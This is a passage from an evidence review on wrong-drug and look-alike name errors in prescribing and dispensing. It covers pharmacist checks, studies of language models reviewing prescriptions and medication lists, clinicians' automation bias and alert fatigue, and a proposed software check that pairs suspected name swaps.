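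Once the pharmacist approves the order, a technician usually fills it and a pharmacist compares the product with the order. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the computer checks for a current order that matches the package's code. As in the diazepam case, a wrong order raises no alarm if the package matches it. If the prescriber ordered hydralazine for a patient who needed hydroxyzine, the scan would raise an alarm only if the pharmacy made a second mistake and sent hydroxyzine instead.

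Scanning also works only while a medicine is in its package. Hermann and colleagues point out that staff typically remove tablets from their original packaging when preparing doses, and that usually no professional checks them again before the patient takes them. Injections and inhalers generally stay in labelled packaging until use, so a nurse is more likely to notice the wrong one.

Community pharmacies add a copying step at the start. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process at Amazon Pharmacy. A technician types the prescription into the pharmacy's system, and a pharmacist checks the typed version and looks for interactions with the patient's other drugs. Staff then fill, label and pack the order. By comparing the typed version with the original, the pharmacist can catch a technician's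 mistake, such as entering hydralazine for hydroxyzine. If the doctor chose the wrong drug, the two versions match and the comparison won't reveal the error.

According to *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, a common filling mistake is to take the wrong stock bottle and count its tablets into a correctly labelled vial. Scanning the stock bottle before counting would catch this, and software that recognises tablets from a photograph might too.

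Counselling is the last check in a community pharmacy, and it can catch a prescriber's mistake without access to the medical record. If a pharmacist had told the man with poison ivy that his tablets would lower his blood pressure, he would probably have objected. Telling him only to take one tablet three times a day would not have revealed the mistake.

### How many errors pharmacists catch

The best measurement of product verification comes from the hospital study in which observers found the wrong drug in 554 of 140,755 doses. Lambert reports that pharmacists missed 25% of these errors, so about one dose per thousand would have left the pharmacy with the wrong drug. Lambert treats this as the rate at which patients got the wrong drug, but a nurse might have stopped some of these doses. The pharmacists caught 79% of filling errors of all kinds, so wrong drugs were no easier to spot than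 other mistakes.

The pharmacists at Kyushu, who had product codes to compare, did better and missed only 9% of errors between similar names.

Order verification is harder to measure because there may be no reliable record of what the prescriber meant. *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* collected the errors that pharmacists intercepted at 11 hospitals over six weeks. Such a count shows that the work is useful, but it doesn't show what share of all errors the pharmacists caught.

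Counts of missed errors, by contrast, are likely to be too low. Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* describes a study at a Houston medical centre that found 92 errors in about 1.9 million verified orders (4.87 per 100,000). If one order in a thousand named the wrong drug, the pharmacists would have had to catch at least 95% of about 1,900 wrong-drug orders, which is hard to believe. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a thesis that appears to describe the same study, took its errors from voluntary reports, so the true number was probably much higher.

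The Houston study is more useful for its comparison of quiet and busy shifts:

| Orders verified per pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 2.58 |
| 201 to 400 | 8.44 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 |

Some of this increase occurs because more orders give more chances for error. But between the first two rows, the workload roughly doubles while the errors more than triple, which suggests that pharmacists also checked each order less well. There is no such sign between the second and third rows, and the pattern is uncertain because there were only 92 errors. A pharmacist who verifies 400 orders in eight hours, without taking phone calls or breaks, has 72 seconds for each.

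A second check should help if the two people tend to miss different errors. If each misses a quarter of errors, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error only one time in sixteen. At Kyushu, pharmacists and then nurses together missed 9 of 466 errors between similar names, or about 2%. But two people who read the same wrong entry are likely to miss the same error. A doctor and a pharmacist both checked and approved the entry that gave the Pennsylvania patient the wrong form of isosorbide.

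At an online outpatient service in western China, pharmacists reviewed 552,121 prescriptions and then checked the medicines again at dispensing. *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services* reports that the second check found only six mistakes in the first review, including a prescription for 0.01 of a tablet. The number was probably so low because staff at the second check concentrated on the product and seldom reconsidered the prescription, although the first review may have been almost perfect.

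Pharmacists in a Nebraska survey, *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, said errors and near misses were routine even with double checks, and they mostly blamed workload. The survey cannot show how many errors the second check prevented.

### AI on exam questions and constructed cases

The best language models score at least as well as pharmacists on written tests of prescription review. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) built RxBench, a set of 2,259 questions, from pharmacists' training textbooks. They tested 18 models and gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals, who had two hours and no reference books.

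On single-choice questions, the pharmacists averaged between 83% and 90%, depending on rank, and the best model, Grok-4, scored 94%. The short-answer questions were closer to real work, because answers had to give the type of error and a remedy. The best model on these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.43 out of 1, against 0.32 for the most senior pharmacists. Scores were low partly because an answer with the wrong error type got no marks.

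The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pharmacists, who can look things up at work. It also provides little evidence about name confusion. RxBench has 14 types of error, including a drug that does not fit the diagnosis, but no category for a drug confused with another. Such a mix-up could appear only as a mismatch with the diagnosis, and many mix-ups would not produce one.

A high exam score doesn't show that a model helps pharmacists do their job better. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model does help, using 40 invented patients from 16 specialties whose records contained 91 errors. Six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed some cases alone and others with a report from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the five models tried. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the drug and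 the problem and proposed a safe remedy.

Pharmacists alone got 46% of the errors right, and pharmacists with the model got 61%. The model alone had scored 51% earlier, when the researchers were choosing among the five models. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone caught 52%, and pharmacists with the model caught 66%. These results are encouraging, but the overall differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and six pharmacists are too few for a firm conclusion.

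The model seemed to make the pharmacists worse at catching dosing errors. They caught 52% without it and 43% with it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned up-to-date or local dosing rules, and compare the result with a study in which wrong AI predictions misled radiologists. If the effect is real, it matters for name confusion too, because a pharmacist who accepted a model's output that 150 mg of atenolol was fine would not have called the outside pharmacy and discovered the irbesartan.

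Ong and colleagues had no category for confused names either. They adapted their test errors from the hospital's records of pharmacists' interventions and reported mistakes, so the test could not include name swaps that nobody noticed, which are the errors pharmacists most need help with.

Constructed cases also contain far more errors than real orders. The 40 patients had a median of 13 orders each, with about one error for every six orders, whereas only one to four hospital orders per thousand are for the wrong drug. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* used questions from a national skills competition, with 270 points to assess in 100 prescriptions. A pharmacist taking such a test expects to find errors and keeps looking, but on a normal shift might approve hundreds of orders before seeing one for the wrong drug.

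### AI on real prescriptions

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (September 2026), Liu, Ding and colleagues had two junior pharmacists review 213 real outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other worked with alerts from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model running on the hospital's own server. Senior pharmacists who had not seen the results judged 62 of the prescriptions faulty.

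| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty prescriptions found, of 62 | 34 (55%) | 62 (100%) | 61 (98%) |
| Correct prescriptions flagged, of 151 | 9 (6%) | 15 (10%) | 5 (3%) |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | – | 1.12 minutes |

This is much stronger evidence of a benefit than the Singapore study. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false alarms and only one of its 62 correct alerts. That supports the position of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, which, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, wants AI to assist pharmacists under human oversight, not replace them. But both pharmacists had only one or two years of experience, so more experienced staff might gain less. The times also exclude the 15 to 30 seconds the model needed for each prescription, because it had processed them all beforehand.

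Pharmacists with the model caught 50 of 51 prescriptions in which the drug did not suit the diagnosis, compared with 31 of 51 for pharmacists alone. This is the most relevant result for wrong drugs. The program looked up each drug by its code and gave the model the text of the official package insert, including the conditions the drug treats.

With the lookup, the model also made a false statement on only 4.7% of prescriptions, down from 19.7%. In the Singapore study, by contrast, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet access to reference documents changed its accuracy from 51% to 49%. That system searched for passages by similarity, which can return the wrong passage, whereas a drug code leads to exactly one insert. The tasks were also very different, so the lookup method may not fully explain the difference in results.

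The prescriptions contained about 460 drugs, so at a rate of one to four wrong drugs per thousand, at most two of the 51 mismatches would have been name-confusion errors. The rest presumably had other causes, such as an unapproved use or a diagnosis the doctor had not recorded. The model can evidently detect a mismatch, but the study does not show whether the model or the pharmacist would recognise that a confused drug name had caused one.

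Most of the model's alarms were correct because 29% of the prescriptions were faulty. Liu and colleagues calculate that the share of correct alarms would fall from about 80% to 35% if only 5% were faulty. The share would be far lower for wrong drugs alone. If four prescriptions in a thousand named the wrong drug and the model caught every one, it would raise about 25 false alarms for each wrong drug it caught. If one in a thousand did, it would raise about 100. Some of those false alarms would point to other real problems.

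### AI on whole patient records

Reconciliation involves a patient's whole medication list, which is harder to judge than a prescription for two drugs. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, on the coded health records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had to identify medication problems and say what to do about them, and an experienced clinician graded its answers.

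The clinician found problems in 206 patients, and the model had flagged all of them. It also flagged 12 of the other 71. But it was completely right, about both the problems and the remedy, for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%). Normand and colleagues sorted its mistakes into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Pausing methotrexate without consulting the specialist |
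| Applying guidelines without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding how care works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril, meant to add up to 3.75 mg, as a duplicate |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Describing a brand of isosorbide mononitrate as an opioid |
| Recommending unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

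Drug names caused some of the factual errors. The model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, as a product containing clopidogrel (which prevents blood clots) for one patient, a calcium channel blocker for another, and an opioid for a third. It also misidentified Zapain, which combines codeine and paracetamol, as a mixture of tramadol and paracetamol. The model had no drug database, and looking up each brand's ingredients would probably have prevented these mistakes.

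A database would not have helped with a 95-year-old man whose record listed both ramipril and quinapril, closely related blood-pressure drugs whose names share a stem. The model warned that he was taking both, but according to a note in the record, he was getting ramipril only until quinapril was back in stock. Software that looks for confused names could easily raise the same false alarm, since it searches for similar names on one list.

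The clinician saw the model's answers before judging each patient, which made the clinician more likely to agree with them. Normand and colleagues estimate that this raised the measured accuracy by at least 7.9 percentage points. They also ran the model ten times on each record. It usually repeated its warnings, but when it had not flagged a patient in the first run, it left that patient unflagged in only 63% of later runs. A pharmacist could therefore get different answers about the same list on different days. Newer, stronger models may well do better. But the study had no pharmacist working with the model, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes a pharmacist would have caught.

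### AI in live use

Live trials can show whether an assistant changes what clinicians do with real patients. Normand and colleagues cite a trial of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, in which clinicians with an assistant based on GPT-4o made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Treatment errors are a broad category, and the figure does not show how many involved a wrong drug.

Amazon Pharmacy was an early user of a language model within the pharmacy. Its MEDIC system helps technicians turn a doctor's directions into clear instructions for the patient. A small language model extracts the dose, route, frequency and other parts of the directions, and a program assembles them into a standard sentence. If a part is missing or conflicts with the pharmacy's drug database, the program stops and leaves the technician to write the directions. MEDIC also compares what the technician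 types with the doctor's directions and flags differences, including potentially fatal ones such as typing "once daily" for methotrexate when the doctor wrote "once weekly".

MEDIC's ability to withhold a suggestion turned out to be important. In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a model trained on a larger set of 1.5 million past directions. That model did better on the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC offered a suggestion. But it also made suggestions for the difficult ones that MEDIC skipped, with misleadingly high confidence, and it made 1.5 times as many errors as MEDIC overall.

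When Amazon introduced MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the previous software. A near miss here is an error that a pharmacist catches and sends back for correction. Technicians probably made fewer mistakes, but near misses would also fall if pharmacists came to trust the typed directions and caught fewer of the mistakes. Pais and colleagues did not measure errors that reached patients, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes at the pharmacy.

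MEDIC assumes the selected drug is the right one. If a technician selected hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine, the system could write clear directions for hydralazine. Its safeguards might catch a swap between drugs in different forms, such as eye drops and tablets, because the directions would conflict with the database. They would not catch this swap, because both drugs come as tablets in the same strengths.

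## What happens when clinicians rely on the check

Pharmacists may read an order less carefully when they know that software has already screened it, and after dismissing many false alarms, they may dismiss a correct warning too. The number of errors that reach patients therefore depends on how clinicians respond to the check as well as on the software's accuracy.

Automation bias takes two forms. A clinician may change a correct order for hydralazine to hydroxyzine after a false alarm or, when no warning appears, approve diazepam for a patient who takes temazepam. Alert fatigue is the opposite failure: clinicians see so many false alarms that they dismiss correct ones. Reducing one of these failures can make another worse. If a hospital turns off most of its alarms, staff will probably take the rest more seriously, but they may also assume that an order without an alarm is safe.

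### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both forms of automation bias in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system, with three or eight medicines per case. One order in each case was clearly dangerous for the patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out.

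In three of the cases, the system alerted students only to the dangerous order. In another three, it missed the dangerous order and falsely alerted them to a safe medicine. The remaining three had no alerts, and the students knew this. The students had a standard drug reference throughout. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to double-check with the reference.

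| Alerts | Missed the dangerous order | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but wrong ones left them much worse off than having no alerts. If students reacted the same way regardless of how often the alerts failed, a system would have to catch at least 41% of dangerous orders to match having no system. This is a concern for a name check that covers only the pairs on the ISMP list, because staff who believed it covered every mix-up might miss more errors such as diazepam for temazepam, which is not on the list. The break-even point would differ for pharmacists, who catch more errors unaided.

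The 78% figure may overstate the effect of a missing alert. The cases with a missing alert also had a false alarm, and students who acted on the false alarm may have thought they had solved the case's only problem. The students were also inexperienced, and the alerts failed in half the cases that had them, far more often than they would in a usable system. Interruptions and longer medicine lists made little difference to automation bias.

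### Pharmacists checking pills with AI

Researchers at the University of Michigan studied reliance on AI in product verification, the check that a filled bottle contains the right pills (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*). Thirty pharmacists compared a picture of the filled bottle with a reference picture and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI. Half saw only the AI's assessment of whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of 50 separate predictions, which showed the AI's level of certainty.

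The AI normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly. The researchers chose pictures that lowered this to 79%, so there would be enough mistakes to study. In three checks it mistook one wrong pill for another, but its advice to reject the bottle was still right, so its advice was correct in 82 of the 100 checks. The percentages below are the shares of the pharmacists' decisions that were correct.

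| Pill and AI advice | Checks per pharmacist | Without AI | AI without chart | AI with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI approves it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI approves it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The trial by Lester and colleagues provides very little evidence about the most dangerous situation, in which the software approves a wrong drug, because each pharmacist saw only two such cases. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against this wrong advice, but each group of 15 pharmacists made only 30 of these decisions. Their scores of 76.7% and 83.3% represent 23 and 25 correct decisions, a difference that could easily be chance. Together, the groups got 48 of 60 right (80%), almost the same as pharmacists without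 AI.

The evidence on false rejections is firmer, with 240 decisions in each group. Pharmacists accepted fewer correct pills when the AI advised against them. The AI's advice may not explain the whole drop, because the checks without AI used different pictures, and pictures that confused the AI may also be harder for people.

Overall, the pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time without the aid, 94.2% with the simpler display and 93.1% with the chart. The aid's advice was less accurate than their own decisions, but they still improved with it, so they must have been fairly good at choosing when to follow it.

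The chart seems to have made pharmacists more cautious in general. When the AI correctly approved a pill, pharmacists with the chart rejected about 59 in 1,000, compared with 8 in 1,000 for those without it. Nearly all filled bottles contain the right pills, so in a real pharmacy this caution would cause many unnecessary rechecks. The group with the chart decided a quarter of a second to two seconds faster per check, but they were also about seven years younger on average, which may explain some of the difference.

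Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track the same pharmacists' eyes. When they had AI help, 19% to 26% of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) were on the AI's part of the screen. In about 42% of these checks, they looked at the AI's list of matches before either picture. Looking there first could bias them towards the AI's answer, but they still looked at the filled pills about as often as without AI.

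They also looked at those pills for longer when the advice was wrong, for a median of 1.30 seconds compared with 0.81 when it was right. Perhaps they noticed that the advice conflicted with the picture, although harder pictures would also take longer to check. Tsai and colleagues suggest that pharmacists without the chart spent less time on the pills because they relied too much on the AI. That seems doubtful, because their median time was 0.80 seconds, the same as without AI.

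In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, the group (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) also reports that these pharmacists' trust in the AI after the last check was significantly higher with the chart (p = 0.04). This p-value counts differences in only one direction. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.07, so the evidence is weak.

In a later study, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists did one set of checks with the AI's advice visible from the start and another in which the advice appeared only if it contradicted their decision. When wrong advice appeared after a pharmacist had correctly accepted a pill, trust fell by about 18 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by about 16 points when the wrong advice had been visible from the start.

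This study measured trust, not accuracy, so it cannot show which timing leads to fewer errors. Losing trust in the AI after it makes a mistake can also be reasonable. The more useful finding may be that trust changed by about 3 points on average when the AI identified a pill correctly and by 16 when it did not. If most of a name check's alerts were false alarms, users could quickly lose trust in it, even if it also caught serious errors.

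### Doctors given wrong advice

Research on doctors shows more clearly how harmful wrong advice can be. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

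Experience probably gives clinicians some protection against automation bias, but not enough. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, residents with more training were much less susceptible to this bias, though only about 20 took part.

Sánchez also reviews an experiment closer to the problem of a wrong drug that sets off no alarm. Ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that people can take the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

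Doctors can also be misled by wrong advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

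Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. If these scores average all six cases, the drop in the three cases with errors was probably about twice this 11.6-point gap. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed suggestions were worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot rule out that the training helped somewhat.

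*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that compared AI-assisted work with unaided work. Wrong AI advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were on their own.

Clinicians who agree with a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients. In some consultations the doctors saw an AI's suggested diagnoses, and in others the software recorded the suggestions without showing them. When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 55.8% of consultations if they could see its suggestion, and in 38.8% if they could not.

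The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from about −3 to +37, so the study does not rule out serious over-reliance. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the software. Hard cases mislead both people and software, so a test of a name check should also record how often pharmacists accept the same wrong drug without the software.

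Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign of over-reliance in a much larger trial with real patients. The trial included 2,069 patients who saw specialists at two Chinese hospitals. About two-thirds first talked to a chatbot, which wrote a report suggesting a diagnosis and tests. When a program was used to identify these patients from the specialists' notes, it did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

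That conclusion is too strong. If the chatbot usually reached the same diagnosis the specialist would have reached alone, the notes would look much the same whether or not the specialist copied it. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial did not test how specialists respond to wrong advice. The chatbot did not visibly change their decisions, which is reassuring, but it could still have misled them in a few cases.

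The best evidence that clinicians rely on the check sensibly may be the Chinese prescription study by Liu and colleagues, in which pharmacists dismissed most of the false alarms and almost none of the correct alerts. But the model found every faulty prescription in that study, so the pharmacists never faced an error it had missed.

Long use of AI might also weaken people's skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only early evidence of a possible loss of skill. A hospital that relied on a name check would still need staff who could catch errors when the software was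 unavailable.

### Alarms that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians override most alerts in some systems. At the Illinois hospital, prescribers went ahead with 98% of the orders that set off an indication alert. In the live test of MedAware, a system that flags unusual prescriptions, clinicians left 52% of flagged prescriptions unchanged. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of cases.

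These rates are hard to compare because a clinician who overrides an alarm is often right. Most of the Illinois alerts probably appeared because the problem list was incomplete, and only about one in 700 caught an error, even counting mix-ups between two forms of the same drug. A better measure of alert fatigue is the share of correct alarms that clinicians dismiss, but calculating it requires knowing which alarms were correct. Nobody seems to have measured this for name-confusion alarms in a hospital. The very low share in the Chinese prescription study is encouraging, but most of that study's alarms were correct, and pharmacists would probably be less attentive if nearly all the alarms were false.

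An individual user can't easily judge how good an alarm system is. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and had no way to count the cases it missed.

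Students' reasons for overriding correct alerts are also relevant to reconciliation. Some wrote that the order was the patient's usual dose, and others named the condition that the medicine was for. Both reasons are sensible if the drug name is right. But if a nurse has entered diazepam on the home list instead of temazepam, diazepam will look like the patient's usual medicine, and a prescriber who overrides an alert for that reason is relying on the mistaken entry.

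Clinicians can also fail to use good advice for reasons that probably don't involve alert fatigue. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why access to GPT-4 helped so little. The doctors may have asked poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

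### From pill pictures to drug names

The pill studies are the closest evidence on how pharmacists would respond to a name check, but a name check's advice can be harder to verify. A pharmacist who doubts the pill AI can compare the two pictures on the screen again in a few seconds. When a medication history contains a wrong name, the order and the home list may agree, and the only evidence of the mistake may be at an outside pharmacy or in the patient's memory. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, so clinicians would probably rely on a name check more than the Michigan pharmacists relied on the pill AI.

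In both tasks, the software may be least reliable where a person most needs a second opinion. In the timing study by Kim and colleagues, 93% of the AI's misidentifications were between pills of the same colour and shape. A language model may likewise confuse names with the same stem, which people also find hard to tell apart.

Errors were also far more common in the pill experiments than in practice. About a quarter of the bottles held the wrong pills, and the pharmacists learned after every check with AI whether they had been right. On a ward, only one to four orders per thousand are for the wrong drug, and staff may never find out about an error they miss. People who rarely see the software fail have little reason to doubt it. Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias. A more accurate check can still leave fewer errors overall, but its users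 will probably be worse at catching the ones it misses.

False alarms could do more damage when checking drug names than when checking pills. A pharmacist who wrongly rejects a bottle causes a delay while someone checks it again, but a prescriber who wrongly changes a drug creates a wrong-drug error. If one order in a thousand is wrong, a check with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises about 62 false alarms for each error it catches. If prescribers switched to the wrong drug after one in 62 false alarms, the check would create as many errors as it prevented. At four wrong orders per thousand, that would happen at about one in 16.

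Nobody knows how often prescribers would change a correct order because of a false alarm. In the Michigan trial, when the AI wrongly rejected correct pills, the share that pharmacists also rejected rose from about 5% to between 14% and 19%, but a prescriber who knows why a patient needs a drug should be harder to mislead. The risk is probably greatest when a nurse or technician is copying a list for a patient they have just met. An alarm that prompts the user to enter what the patient takes the drug for is safer than one that offers a one-click replacement, because if the order is correct, the right answer will confirm it.

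### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Warning people about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. The students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. Lyell and colleagues report little success from earlier attempts to reduce the bias, which included training, prompts to verify the advice, and deliberately exposing users to software failures.

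**Showing uncertainty** has weak support from the Michigan trial and would probably cause more unnecessary rechecks. It also requires a trustworthy measure of uncertainty, which a language model's wording does not provide. A hospital could instead show how often similar alerts had been right. In Illinois, an alert for nitroprusside was far more likely to catch an error than one for metoprolol, so seeing both rates would give a prescriber good reason to treat the two alerts differently.

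**Judging first** means clinicians record their own answer before they see the software's. Kim and colleagues cite two studies with opposite results. Doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own judgment, but veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it from the start, because they rarely changed their minds once they had recorded an answer.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the AI go first with having the doctor go first, using 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4. The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. The trial also included no deliberately wrong advice, so it did not directly test protection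 against automation bias.

In the trial, the doctors' answers apparently influenced the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent. The list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when the doctor answered first, against 3% when the AI went first. If a nurse typed diazepam and the software then read both that entry and the original "tiazepam", it might just return diazepam too. To give a useful second opinion, the software should interpret the original entry before it receives the nurse's version.

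Showing advice only when the software's reading differs from the nurse's would save time, but if both read "tiazepam" as diazepam, no message would appear. The software should therefore also flag any entry that doesn't exactly match a drug name, even when the two readings are the same.

**Showing the evidence** is probably the most promising remedy for a name check, although no study here has tested it for that purpose. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped most in tasks such as finding growths during colonoscopy because the doctor can quickly inspect the spot the software marks. A name check could similarly display the original spelling, "tiazepam 15 mg", beside the available strengths of diazepam and temazepam. The nurse could then see that 15 mg is an odd strength for diazepam without trusting the software.

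Evidence of this kind differs from a model's explanation of its own answer. Sánchez warns that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer and can increase trust without helping people spot mistakes. The evidence should also be on the same screen as the alarm. In the prescribing experiment, students who received wrong alerts missed most of the dangerous orders even though the drug reference was readily available from the order screen. Putting the evidence on the same screen may not always be enough, since Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

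**Rare test errors** are false orders that a hospital inserts to see whether staff catch them. They would remind pharmacists that the wrong drug is sometimes ordered, and the hospital could tell them afterwards what they had missed. Some test errors should not set off the software's alarm, because otherwise staff could pass every test just by following it. The system would have to block each false order before anyone filled it, and the tests would take time away from real patients.

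Exposing people to software failures has had poor results, which is a reason to doubt that test errors would make staff much more vigilant. Test errors would be more useful for measuring how much staff rely on the check. If a pharmacist caught 75 of 100 test errors that the software had not flagged, the pharmacist's true detection rate would probably be between 66% and 83%. The hospital could compare that rate with the same pharmacist's results without the software to find out whether the check was making its staff less careful.

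## Putting the checks together and testing them

A hospital can combine checks on names, diagnoses and pharmacy records. In an invented case, a woman with high blood pressure takes hydralazine 25 mg three times a day at home. When she is admitted, a doctor means to continue it but picks hydroxyzine 25 mg three times a day from the menu. Both drugs come in 25 mg tablets and the dose is ordinary for either, so the order looks normal on its own.

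In a plain comparison of the two lists, hydralazine appears as an omission and hydroxyzine as an addition. Doctors often pause blood-pressure drugs in hospital, and many patients need treatment for itching, so a pharmacist who reviews the two changes separately could accept both. The woman would then lose a drug she needs and get a sedating antihistamine.

### Joining two differences into one suspected swap

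A name-aware program could handle the case like this:

1. It stores every entry exactly as someone wrote it, along with its source.
2. It looks up each name in a drug catalogue and pairs the entries that have the same ingredient.
3. It compares each unpaired drug on the home list with each unpaired order, using spelling and sound, and both brand and generic names. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine are three letters apart, so it joins them into one suspected swap.
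4. It compares strength and frequency. Here they are identical, which makes a swap more likely, since a newly started drug would match the old one's dose only by coincidence.
5. It looks for a condition that each drug treats. The problem list includes high blood pressure but not itching or anxiety.
6. It checks the outside pharmacy's record, which shows hydralazine every month and no hydroxyzine.
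7. It shows all this evidence to a person, who decides.

Step 3 causes far fewer false alarms than a search of the whole drug catalogue. If three home drugs and four orders are left over, the program has only 12 pairs to compare. The 1999 formula by Lambert and colleagues wrongly flagged about 4% of random pairs, so it would raise about one false alarm for every two such patients. The real number would be somewhat higher, because hospitals often replace a drug with a related one whose name has the same stem.

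Step 5 needs a complete list of each drug's uses. According to *Hydralazine-Induced ANCA Vasculitis Presenting With Pericarditis*, doctors also give hydralazine for some kinds of heart failure and for dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. If the list included only ordinary high blood pressure, the program would wrongly flag those prescriptions.

The same article mentions that hydralazine can cause a lupus-like illness, sometimes with a rash. A doctor who suspected this might stop hydralazine and order hydroxyzine for the itching. The medication lists and pharmacy record would then look the same as if someone had selected hydroxyzine by mistake. Telling the two apart would require asking the doctor or finding a note explaining the decision.

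### Harder versions of the case

Suppose the admitting nurse writes hydroxyzine instead of hydralazine on the home list, and the doctor copies it into the orders. The two lists agree, but the outside pharmacy's record still shows hydralazine, so a program that also compared this record would find the swap. The diagnosis check might report that hydroxyzine has no recorded reason. It would be less likely to reveal the missing hydralazine, because many patients who take it also take other blood-pressure drugs, which would make the condition look treated.

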